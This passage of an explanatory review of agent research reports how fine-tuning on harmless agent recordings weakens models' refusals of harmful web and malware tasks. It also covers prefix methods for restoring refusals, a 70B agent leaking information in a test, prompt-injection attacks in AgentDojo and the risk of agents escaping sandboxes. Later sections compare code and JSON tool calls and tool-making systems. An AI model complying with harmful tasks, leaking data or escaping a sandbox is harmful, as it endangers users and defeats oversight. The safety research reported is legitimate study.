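One explanation is that the new training overwrites the old refusals. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found signs of this in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. The trained model assigned harmful sentences roughly the same probability as the base model, which had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Giordani concludes that the training restored harmful behaviour from the base model rather than creating it. However, the model was trained on harmful data, so the result may not apply to training on harmless recordings.

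Refusals may also depend on the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave in WebDojo began with "I cannot". After web training, the model instead gave high probability to words that start an action. This is expected, because the recordings it imitated start an action at the point where a refusal would begin.

Hahm and colleagues then forced the trained Llama to start every response with "I can't". Its attack success in WebDojo fell from 76.2% to zero. Their main results give a starting figure of 61.9% for what appears to be the same agent, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But a model that has just written "I can't" tends to decline any request, and the agent's success on ordinary web tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%.

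Better evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Hahm and colleagues trained one to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with a positive score meaning harmful. The trained Llama agent's score on harmful web tasks was 6.14 when averaged over the whole input, but −4.87 at the last token before its response. So the information that a request is harmful seems to survive training without leading to a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning in general disrupts a mechanism on the output side that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

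The probe may detect a general tendency to refuse more than any judgement about harm. Pushing Llama's activations in the "harmful" direction made it refuse 96% of harmful tasks, but also 98% of harmless ones.

The third explanation is that a more competent agent completes more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. The refusal rates make it possible to check this roughly. If r is the refusal rate and c is the share of unrefused harmful tasks that the agent completes, then

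attack success rate = (1 − r) × c.

For Qwen on the web, the completion rate among tasks it didn't refuse (c) rose from 9 of 61 (15%) to 36 of 55 (65%), while refusals became more common. The whole rise in attack success therefore came from c. For Llama, c rose from 35% to 67% and the refusal rate (r) fell from 32% to 8%. Llama's attack success would have risen from 24% to 32% if only r had changed, and to 46% if only c had changed, so lost refusals seem to account for the smaller part of the rise even in the clearest web case. This calculation assumes that no run counts as both refused and completed, and that the refused tasks were about as easy as the rest.

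But greater skill alone can't explain Llama's coding results. Its score on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8% after training, while it refused fewer harmful tasks and completed more of them. Even this evidence is a little shaky, because a second set of results gives the trained agent 84.3% on the same ordinary tasks.

A rise in attack success therefore doesn't by itself show that refusals have weakened. An experimenter needs to sort every harmful run into refused, failed or completed, both before and after training, and also test the agent on a harmless version of each task. WebDojo includes such versions, such as buying bananas instead of cocaine. A fall in the refusal rate would show that refusals have weakened, while an equal rise in completion on the harmless tasks and on the harmful tasks that the agent attempts would likely be due to greater skill.

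A further test is to put the same harmful requests to the model in ordinary chat. If it still refuses them there, it hasn't lost the ability to refuse, and the problem is in how it responds when it acts as an agent.

The untrained model needs the chat test as well, because working as an agent can weaken refusals without any training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that read images refused less often when they could use tools, seemingly in part because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Shao and colleagues saw an even larger effect when they gave Qwen3-Coder-480B a written memory of strategies from earlier, harmless coding tasks. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

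That memory experiment used a far larger model than any of the fine-tuning experiments. The newest closed models that Hahm and colleagues trained, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, are now several generations old, and the open ones had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Shao and colleagues' AgentGen result extends the pattern to 70 billion parameters. So does *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool use. In a test scenario where the agent could leak information, it did so in 15.5% of runs after this training, up from 4.6%. The experiment measured leaking, not refusals, and other tests for scheming found none. None of this shows how much harmless agentic training would weaken refusals in the strongest models of 2026.

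### Restoring refusals

Forcing an agent to open with "I can't" blocks harmless work too, so Hahm and colleagues looked for a better opening. In their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), GPT-4o writes short openings for the agent's responses. Each opening is scored on how often the agent refuses harmful tasks and how often it doesn't refuse harmless ones. GPT-4o then writes new openings based on the best so far, and after several rounds the method selects the one with the highest total score. For Llama's web agent, the selected opening is a one-sentence reminder to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones.

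With this sentence in front of every response, Llama refused 79% of harmful web tasks, up from 8%. Across the models, refusal rates rose by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks. Ordinary task success fell by 1.8% on average and by 5% at worst. The large rise in refusals with little loss of ordinary task success is a good reason to doubt that the agents had lost the ability to refuse, though the sentence also contains a new instruction to refuse.

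The gains were uneven, and Llama still refused only 36% of harmful coding tasks. PING also requires control over the start of the model's response, which companies that sell access to closed models may not allow. For those models, Hahm and colleagues put the sentence at the end of the user's prompt. That worked on Gemini, whose refusal rate on coding tasks reached 69%, but with the same placement the refusal rate of Llama's web agent was 14%.

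Shao and colleagues tried to repair the weights instead. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model that had started from a base model to prefer safe answers, using 1,000 pairs of examples. Its HarmBench safe rate had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% after self-training, and the repair raised it to 62.75%. They call the repair insufficient, but it recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers lost in a set of 400 requests, and the remaining gap of five could easily be chance. Repairing the coding models, which had lost nearly all their malware refusals, would be a harder test.

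Keeping refusals in the training data from the start probably makes more sense. AgentAlign, one of several such methods surveyed in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), mixes refusals of harmful agent tasks with recordings of harmless tool use. The format of the refusals seems to matter too. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks on the AgentHarm test when its training included explicit safety checks before acting, but 59% when the training had only a general block of reasoning in their place.

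FATE, the method in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), turns an agent's own failures into corrected training examples. It cut compliance with AgentHarm's harmful requests from 64–78% to 9–16%, depending on the type of harm. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, task success rose, but at least half of the attacks still worked.

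## What changes when an agent may write code instead of picking from a list?

An operator can also expand what an agent can do without retraining its model, by changing the form its actions may take. In most harnesses, an action is one tool call in a fixed format, usually JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. Some harnesses instead accept a program, which can call the same tools inside loops and conditions and keep their results in variables.

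### One task in two forms

Suppose the biologist has a folder of 50 images. She wants the agent to count the cells in each one and flag any image with more than 300, so she can check it by hand. The harness offers `list_images`, `count_cells` and `flag_image`. A JSON action looks like this:

```
{"tool": "count_cells", "arguments": {"path": "image_01.tif"}}
```

The model writes the call, receives the count and writes the next call. If six images have more than 300 cells, it needs one turn to list the files, 50 to count, six to flag and one to answer, or 58 in total. With code, it can write this:

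```
flagged = []
for path in list_images():
    if count_cells(path) > 300:
        flag_image(path)
        flagged.append(path)
print(flagged)
```

That takes two turns, one for the program and one for the answer.

The gap is smaller if the harness accepts several independent JSON calls in one turn. The agent could then list the files, request all 50 counts, flag six images and answer in four turns. But the model would still have to read all 50 counts, compare each with 300 and copy the right file names. The program does this itself and shows the model only the six names.

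However, the model must write the program before seeing any results. If `count_cells` returns a record such as `{"count": 214}` instead of a bare number, the comparison with 300 fails. An agent making JSON calls would see the first record and continue.

### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early comparison, which tested 17 models with actions in code, JSON and a fixed text format. In the paper's code-based method, CodeAct, the model writes every action in Python and receives the output or error message.

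For tasks that combine several tools, they wrote a benchmark called M³ToolEval, with 82 problems in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing. A run ended after a correct answer or ten turns. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Success with code / JSON / text (%) | Average turns with code / JSON / text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4 / 52.4 / 53.7 | 5.5 / 7.6 / 7.7 |
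| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1 / 56.1 / 45.1 | 6.6 / 7.6 / 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 / 39.0 / 29.3 | 7.2 / 8.3 / 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2 / 26.8 / 20.7 | 7.0 / 8.8 / 9.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 / 31.7 / 24.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 / 8.9 |
| Lemur-70B | 13.4 / 15.9 / 12.2 | 9.1 / 9.3 / 9.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.0 / 3.7 / 3.7 | 9.1 / 9.8 / 9.8 |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, including two ties, one of them for a model that solved nothing in any format. Stronger models generally gained more. The ten-turn limit also favoured code, because an agent that needs twelve separate calls runs out of turns even if it chooses every call correctly.

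Code's advantage seems to come from combining calls. On API-Bank, where each test needs only one call, code was best for eight of the 17 models. The newer GPT-4 had the highest success rate with code on M³ToolEval, but on API-Bank it did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest that companies had trained their closed models specifically to write JSON calls.

The researchers also fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, to act in code. The training data contained 7,139 recorded runs by stronger models, along with about 69,000 examples of general conversation and reasoning. The researchers favoured runs in which the model made an error and then fixed it. The Mistral version of the resulting model, CodeActAgent, solved 12.2% of M³ToolEval, while the standard Mistral chat model solved none. The Llama version still solved none. Both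 versions also improved on computer tasks that use text actions, with Mistral rising from 0.5% to 46.2%, so training on code did not limit them to code.

### Newer models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 309 problems from BFCL v4, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven of the models scored at least as well with code as with JSON. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points each, while the five Anthropic models gained between 0 and 6.5.

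The other three models did much worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three tended to write the two characters `\n` where a program needs a line break, so their longer scripts crashed. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse with code even though it is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which lost no accuracy. An operator should test the particular model with code before relying on it.

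Code helped most clearly when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a request needed about 70, but with code it made all 100 in the largest test. When each call depended on the one before, code was better for six models, equal for one and worse for seven. These chain results are weak evidence about real tools, because the functions only recorded their inputs. A model writing code had to work out each intermediate result itself, which it could do for a sum but not for the number of cells in an image.

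Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used tools that return data. He built a simulated office with 42 tools for things like invoices, calendars and support tickets, and checked the state of the office after each run. Three open models attempted 119 tasks. With JSON, the model saw descriptions of all 42 tools. With code, it searched for tools and received a short Python description of each, including the form of the data it returns. In another test, Rai removed that last piece of information:

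| Model | Success with JSON | Success with code | Code, return format not described | Tokens per task, JSON → code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 → 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 → 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 → 7,553 |

When the tool descriptions left out the return format, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON. The cell-counting program had the same problem with `{"count": 214}`, and a sentence about the return format in each tool's description largely prevents it. Anyone who lets an agent write code should describe what the tools return as carefully as what they accept.

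The table overstates the effect of code alone, because the code agents also had shorter tool lists. In a fairer comparison, a small model first picked a few tools for both kinds of agent. Code still raised success from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron, and cut tokens by 62% to 72%. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. After Rai adjusted for this, only Qwen's gain on a combined measure of success, tokens and time was statistically significant.

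A robot episode in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) shows where the savings come from. GPT-6 Astra had to pick up a bowl and put it in the right place. With tool calls, it moved the arm one step at a time and received three camera images after every move. It finished on its 17th model call, after 33 images and 816,000 tokens. With code, it put several movements in each program and requested images only when it needed them. It finished on its sixth call, after five images and 156,000 tokens.

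Writing code does not always take fewer turns than picking from a list. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) compared two agents on map data that were identical except for this difference. The agent that wrote code was more accurate (97.1% vs. 85.7%) but took slightly more turns on average (1.35 vs. 1.27).

### Functions that the agent keeps

In the cell-counting example, people supplied every tool the program called. DynaSaur, the 2024 system by Nguyen and colleagues, also lets the agent define functions of its own. The system works as follows:

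1. The prompt contains a task and a short list of functions written by people, such as a web browser and a file reader.
2. The model writes Python that calls these functions, defines new ones or does both.
3. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns the result or an error message.
4. The software stores any new function with a one-line description of its purpose.

If Aᵍₜ is the set of stored functions after step t, and f(aₜ) is the set of functions that action aₜ defines, then

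Aᵍₜ = Aᵍₜ₋₁ ∪ f(aₜ).

There would eventually be too many stored functions to fit in the prompt, so the agent has to look them up. It writes a query, which the software converts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning. The software returns the ten functions whose descriptions have the most similar vectors. Looking up functions is itself an action, so the agent decides when to do it.

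Suppose the biologist buys a microscope that saves images in a format `open_image` can't read. An agent limited to the list can't open the images, but a DynaSaur agent can write a function that reads the format with an existing Python package, if it has the package or permission to download it. It can then reuse the function on later images.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that may require web searches, spreadsheets or images but have short answers that are easy to check. With GPT-4o, DynaSaur answered 38.2% correctly, compared with 29.0% for the best other agent they reran with the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o alone. That put it at the top of GAIA's public leaderboard in November 2024. They then removed parts of the system and tested it on GAIA's 165 validation questions:

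| Supplied tools | Can write functions | Keeps functions from earlier tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.8% |
| Yes | No | No | 35.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23.0% |
| No | Yes | No | 21.8% |

The tools written by people mattered most by far. Adding them to the full system raised the score by almost 19 points, or 31 more questions answered correctly. Letting the agent write functions added six correct answers, and letting it keep them added another five. The last two gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs to check.

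The researchers also looked at 22 questions that the full system answered correctly and the version without new functions got wrong. With help from another model, they judged that 13 of these failures came from a missing or inadequate tool, and in each case the full system had written its own code instead. So the agent can still succeed when no tool on the list fits. But the full system's net gain was only 11 questions. If these were the same runs as in the table, it must also have failed about 11 questions that the simpler version got right.

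DynaSaur's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o is several generations old, but commercial products have adopted the idea of acting through programs. Rai lists Cloudflare's Code Mode and Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, which offer tools from MCP servers as functions that a program can call. In his own version, the agent has just two tools, one to search for functions and one to run a script. But it searches functions that people supplied and does not build up a collection of its own. Patel and colleagues still call JSON the dominant format in deployed agents.

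### Choosing from thousands of actions

Once an agent can add to its own list of actions, the list can become very long. One remedy is to show the model only a few options at each step. *DYNAACT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for science and mathematics questions. Its "actions" are general hints for the next step of reasoning, not tool calls. A language model extracted 40,822 hints from about 25,000 problems, and DynaAct selects five at each step.

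A good selection contains hints that are useful now and different from one another. DynaAct measures this with a function F. Let s be the reasoning so far, A a set of hints and e a trained model that turns either into a vector. The product e(s)·e(a) estimates how useful hint a is in situation s, and e(a)·e(b) measures how similar two hints are. Then

F(A; s) = α log Σ exp(e(s)·e(a)) + β Σ min (1 − e(a)·e(b)).

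Both sums run over every hint a in A. The minimum is over the other hints b in A, so it gives the distance from a to its nearest neighbour. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.1, so usefulness counts for much more than variety.

Suppose a question asks when a population of cells that doubles every six hours will pass 3,000, and the method must choose two of these three hints:

- p: "write repeated doubling as a power of two", with usefulness 0.9
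- q: "write the growth with an exponent", with usefulness 0.8
- r: "check whether the answer must be a whole number", with usefulness 0.5

Hints p and q are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. Hint r has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The method is greedy, which means that it adds whichever hint raises F the most at each stage. The formula has no variety value for a single hint, so take it as zero. Hint p then comes first, with F = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the second place,

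F({p, q}) = 0.9 × log(e^0.9 + e^0.8) + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 1.40

F({p, r}) = 0.9 × log(e^0.9 + e^0.5) + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 1.45.

The method picks r, although q is more useful on its own, because q adds little to p.

A function is submodular if adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. The example fits this pattern, since adding q to {p} raises F by 0.59, while adding q to {p, r} raises it by only 0.31. Zhao and colleagues state that F is always submodular, which would support greedy selection, but the formula as printed is not always submodular. For example, if a set contains two hints with opposite vectors and a usefulness of zero, adding a near-copy of one of them raises F by about 0.16. If the set already contains another near-copy, adding the same hint raises F by about 0.26. Greedy selection may still work well, but it has no general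 guarantee here.

After selecting five hints, DynaAct simulates how the solution might continue from each and follows the most promising one. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 61.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. rStar, a similar method with five fixed actions written by people, solved 54.2%. DynaAct's score fell to 53.8% without the variety term and to 53.4% without the usefulness term. Since rStar also chose among five actions, the gain came from offering better options, not fewer. Nobody tested the model with a much longer list, so the result doesn't show how much a long list would have hurt.

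Rai came closer to testing that by using a small model to narrow the 42 tools to about three before passing them to the code agent. Over 238 tasks, the success rate rose from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron, but fell slightly for Qwen, the strongest of the three. After he accounted for the tokens and time used and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant. Weaker models may benefit from a shorter list, but the evidence is thin. On 3 of the first 119 tasks, the small model left out a tool that the agent needed.

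### When a complete set is still too small

Mayorquín Posadas and Vega (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Enough*, found a case where a longer list clearly helped. They used Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent could place up to 50 live cells on a 200 × 200 grid, and its score was the number of cells alive after 300 steps.

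The basic actions, B, were to place a cell, remove a cell and look at the board. This set is complete, because it can produce any permitted starting pattern. In each round, GPT-4o-mini added one new action made from the basic ones, such as placing a whole row. It did this without seeing any scores. If A* is the set of added actions, the agent's full set is

B* = B ∪ A*.

The researchers then compared B with B* after 40 rounds, with 30 runs for each combination of model and action set. GPT-4o-mini's median score rose from 50 with B to 93 with B*. The median for o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before acting, rose from 40 to 253. The simpler model with the larger set therefore beat the reasoning model with only the basic actions. A score near 50 suggests that an agent had done little more than place its allowance of cells.

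Every run had the same limit on tool calls, and placing 50 cells individually takes 50 calls. Some patterns may therefore have been out of reach with B in practice, even though B was complete. The players also couldn't write code. An agent that can write a loop doesn't need a separate action for placing a row, so the benefit might be smaller for such an agent.

Adding actions helped only up to a point. The median score began to climb at about round seven, levelled off near 100 by round 25 and stayed there up to round 40. Mayorquín Posadas and Vega warn that a very large set of actions could lead to worse choices, which they call a paradox of choice, but scores did not fall in their tests. They tested only one game, so we don't know where scores would level off in other tasks.

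On this evidence, the number of functions matters less than whether they include the right shortcuts and whether the model can find them. An agent can store thousands of functions if it sees only a handful at a time.

### What becomes harder to check

A fixed list of tools limits the agent but makes its actions easy to check. When the model calls `flag_image` on a file, the harness can confirm that the tool exists and that the argument is a file name. It can also apply a simple rule, such as allowing every flag but requiring the biologist's approval for any deletion.

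A program is harder to judge before it runs than a single call picked from a list. Suppose the agent writes a loop that deletes every image in which `count_cells` returns zero. The biologist can read and approve those three lines, but nobody knows which files they will delete until `count_cells` runs. If `count_cells` has a bug and returns zero for dark images, the program may delete them all before the model sees any results. A JSON agent could make the same mistake, but the harness could stop it at the first deletion.

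The harness can recover some of this control if every tool call inside the program still passes through it. It can then pause at each deletion, as it would with JSON, but only if the program has no other way to delete files. Ordinary Python can delete files without a tool call, so the operator has to rely on the sandbox and file permissions. Wang and colleagues warned that an agent free to run code might break out of its sandbox.

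With a capable model, code is the better choice for most work that involves many calls or large results. Actions that are hard to undo should stay outside the program as separate calls. The biologist can let the agent count and flag images in a loop, and have it ask her before it deletes one.

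## How does one model make tools that another can reuse?

In DynaSaur, the model that wrote a function also called it later. But a function is text, so any model that can write a correct call can use it. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two models in a framework called LATM. A strong, expensive model, the tool maker, writes one function for each kind of task. A cheaper model, the tool user, calls that function for every new question of the same kind. In the main experiments, GPT-4 made the tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo used them. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

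### From six examples to a tool

The tool maker needs six solved examples of a task, and it works in three steps:

1. It reads three of the examples and writes a general Python function that solves them, using only Python's standard library. If the function crashes, the maker sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
2. It writes a unit test for each of the other three examples. The test turns the question into arguments, calls the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, the maker sees the error and rewrites the call, again up to three times.
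3. It combines the function and the three working calls, each next to its question, into one prompt. Cai and colleagues call this the wrapped tool.

The tool user receives the wrapped tool with a new question and writes a similar call. Software runs the call and, if necessary, converts the result into the right format, such as a multiple-choice letter.

In the second step, the maker corrects only the call, not the function. Suppose it has written `count_cells` and tests it on an image in which the biologist counted 214 cells. The function returns 198 because it merges touching cells. Changing the call can't fix that, but the maker can lower the brightness threshold in the call until the function also counts some specks of dust and returns 214. The test then passes, and the tool user receives the call with the bad threshold as an example to copy.

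LATM discards a tool if its tests keep failing, but it will accept a function that works on three examples and fails on other inputs. The meeting scheduler that Cai and colleagues published has a flaw of this kind. It compares one free slot of person A with one free slot of person B at a time, so if both people list 12:00–12:30 and 12:30–13:00 as separate slots, it finds no time for a one-hour meeting. The tool user still scored 100% on the scheduling test, so evidently no question required combining adjacent slots.

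Error messages also rarely helped the tool maker, which used them to correct a mistake only twice in 60 attempts at making a tool. The tests mainly helped by giving the tool user examples of calls.

### A puzzle with five books

In one of the tasks, logical deduction, the model has to work out the order of five objects. In a published example, the objects are five books on a shelf, and the model has to name the one that is third from the left. The gray book is to the right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is to the right of the white one but to the left of the orange one.

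GPT-4's tool tries the possible orders one at a time and returns the first that meets every condition. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```
def find_order(objects, conditions):
    for order in permutations(objects):
        if all(holds(order) for holds in conditions):
            return order
```

The tool user doesn't have to solve the puzzle. It only has to translate the sentences into conditions:

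```
books = ["white", "green", "brown", "gray", "orange"]
conditions = [
    lambda row: row.index("orange") < row.index("gray"),
    lambda row: row.index("green") == 3,
    lambda row: row.index("white") < row.index("brown"),
    lambda row: row.index("brown") < row.index("orange"),
]
print(find_order(books, conditions)[2])
```

Python counts positions from zero, so position 3 is the fourth place and `[2]` picks the third book. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The eleventh order the function tries is white, brown, orange, green, gray, so the answer is orange.

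The function doesn't check whether the solution is unique. If the tool user leaves out the first condition, the function stops at the order white, brown, gray, green, orange and returns gray. That answer is wrong, but the function doesn't crash and nothing in the output shows the mistake.

### Results from 2023

Cai and colleagues tested LATM on six tasks with 240 questions each. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers without and with GPT-4's tool. The last column shows how many of each model's five attempts produced a tool that passed its tests.

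| Task | GPT-3.5, without → with tool | GPT-4, without → with tool | Valid tools made by GPT-4 / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order five objects | 66.4 → 79.7 | 88.8 → 86.6 | 3 / 0 |
| Follow swaps among five people | 61.6 → 99.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 4 / 0 |
| Close open brackets | 20.4 → 92.2 | 63.6 → 87.5 | 5 / 5 |
| Sort words | 59.2 → 98.3 | 90.9 → 99.1 | 5 / 5 |
| Find a number from its remainders | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 5 / 5 |
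| Schedule a meeting | 18.9 → 100.0 | 55.6 → 100.0 | 3 / 0 |

With the tools, GPT-3.5 averaged 95.0% and GPT-4 averaged 95.5%, so once GPT-4 had made the tools, there was little reason to pay for it to use them on these tasks. GPT-3.5 did better on the bracket task because GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

The gains over the models without tools are harder to interpret. On the last two tasks, those models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also had no Python on any task, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of GPT-4's function from the benefit of running code at all.

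GPT-3.5 made valid tools for only three of the six tasks. Most of its failed tools worked only on the examples it had seen. Using a tool also takes some skill. With the same `find_order` function, an older model called davinci answered 11.6% of the ordering questions, below the 20% expected from guessing, presumably because many of its calls didn't work. It scored 99.6% on the remainder task, where it had to copy a few numbers into a call, which is much easier than turning sentences into conditions for the ordering questions.

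Passing on written reasoning instead of a function did not help. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% on ordering objects when given worked solutions from GPT-4 as examples, compared with 66.4% when given solutions written by people.

### The dispatcher and the cache of tools

In practice, questions don't arrive sorted by task, so Cai and colleagues added a third model, the dispatcher, which reads each new question along with short descriptions of the existing tools. If a tool fits, the question goes to the tool user. If none does, a strong model or a person answers it, and the software stores the question. Once it has stored enough questions of that kind, the tool maker writes a tool for them.

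The stored tools work as a cache, a store of past work that can be reused. An ordinary cache for a language model keeps answers and returns them when someone asks nearly the same question. If the biologist asks about image 12 twice, this cache can return the first count, but it has no answer for image 13, while a cache that holds the `count_cells` tool can handle both images.

As the dispatcher, GPT-3.5 chose the right tool from a set of six 95% of the time. On a mix of familiar and new tasks, it correctly decided whether a new tool was necessary 96% of the time. But this was an easy test, because tasks like sorting words and scheduling a meeting have little in common. Choosing would be harder if the library had one tool for counting cells and another for counting bacterial colonies.

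If the dispatcher misses a suitable tool, the operator pays for one unnecessary call to the strong model, but if it picks an unsuitable tool, the user may get a wrong answer with no warning.

### When a tool pays for itself

Let M be the cost of making a tool. Let s be the cost of having the strong model answer one request itself, and w the cost of having the weak model answer it with the tool. For N requests, the strong model costs sN and the tool costs M + wN. The tool is cheaper when

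M + wN < sN, or N > M / (s − w).

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool costs $1.00 to make (M), and each request costs $0.03 with the strong model (s) and $0.002 with the weak model (w). Then M / (s − w) = 1.00 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7, so the tool pays for itself at the 36th request. After 1,000 requests, the strong model would have cost $30, while making the tool and using it with the weak model would have cost $3. Cai and colleagues gave no total in dollars. They described how the cost grows with the number of requests, which doesn't account for the size of M.

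The formula also assumes that the first attempt at a tool succeeds and that its answers are as good as the strong model's. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of getting a valid tool is M/p. If the strong model has to redo a share q of the answers, and the dispatcher adds a cost d to each request, then

N > (M / p) / (s(1 − q) − w − d).

For ordering objects, GPT-4 made a valid tool in three of five attempts, and GPT-3.5 then got about a fifth of the answers wrong. With p = 0.6, q = 0.2, d = $0.001 and the other prices as before, the break-even point rises from 36 requests to 80, and even this assumes that somebody notices the wrong answers. The saving is still large for a task that comes up every day, but for one that comes up ten times, it is cheaper to have the strong model answer the questions itself.

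### Larger libraries

The dispatcher has to read a description of every tool, which becomes impractical with hundreds of them. The survey *LLM With Tools* (2024) noted the lack of a retrieval system and suggested building one. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already combined tool making with retrieval.

CRAFT builds its library of tools before any user asks a question. To keep the library varied, it repeatedly picks the training problems least similar to those it has already used. GPT-4 writes code to solve them, and the software discards wrong solutions. GPT-4 then turns each remaining solution into a more general function. The software tests these functions and removes duplicates.

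For a new question, the model first guesses the name and description of a tool that would help. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2026) explains that CRAFT then compares the question with the problem each tool came from, the guessed name with the real names, and the guessed description with the real descriptions. This helps when the question and the right tool's description use different words. For example, "Is this sample overgrown?" doesn't mention counting, but a model might guess that answering it requires a tool like `count_cells`.

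CRAFT's libraries cost about $2,500 to build. At the illustrative saving of $0.028 per request, it would take about 89,000 requests to recover that cost. But Yuan and colleagues built the libraries mainly to get better answers. On questions about images, they report an average relative gain in F1 of 43% over the best comparison method. F1 measures how well an answer matches the correct one.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that builds a library of skills, stored as programs, as it plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes tasks that suit the agent's current possessions and skills, such as making a stone shovel. For each task, the software retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a program that can call them. After each run, GPT-4 receives a report of what happened in the game and any error messages. A second copy of GPT-4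 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the software adds the program to the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task. Later skills can call earlier ones, so a program for making a pickaxe can use the existing program for mining wood instead of repeating its code.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues started Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but the library cut the average number of prompting rounds from about 30 to 19. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so this shows that one agent program can use skills made by another, but not that a weaker model could use them.

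The library explains only part of Voyager's advantage. Voyager obtained wooden tools 15.3 times faster than the best earlier method, but it was nearly as fast without the library, needing seven prompting rounds instead of six. The library mattered more later in the game. Only the full system made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. Removing the check by the second GPT-4 reduced the number of items discovered by 73%, although the checker sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider.

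### Repairing the function

CREATOR (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), a system from the same month as LATM, can revise a function after a failed test, which LATM's maker can't do. ChatGPT writes a general tool for each question and then, in a separate step, decides how to call it. An interpreter runs the code, and if there is an error, ChatGPT sees the message and can correct both the tool and the call. This repair step raised accuracy by about 10% in relative terms.

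The idea behind the two separate steps is that the model can first think about the kind of problem and then about the particular numbers. Qian and colleagues compared this with a version that writes the tool and the call together, and with ordinary programs that had the same chance to fix errors. These are the best scores for each, in percent:

| Test | Program with repair | Tool and call together | Tool and call separately |
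|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.9 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
| TabMWP (questions about tables) | 87.3 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Creation Challenge, no hints | 62.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

Separating the steps added one to three points on two tests and nothing on the third. Qian and colleagues report that CREATOR scored 75.5% on Creation Challenge, a test they designed themselves, but only with hints taken from a model solution.

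Reuse helped more in another experiment, which used 100 sets of three questions that needed the same method in different settings, such as calculating profit for different businesses. ChatGPT answered 63.0% correctly when it wrote a new tool each time and 78.3% when a correct tool from one question was available for the others. This kind of reuse requires somebody to know which tool is correct. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a new function that CREATOR wrote to find the lowest number in a table crashed on an empty row, while CRAFT retrieved a function it had already tested and got the answer.

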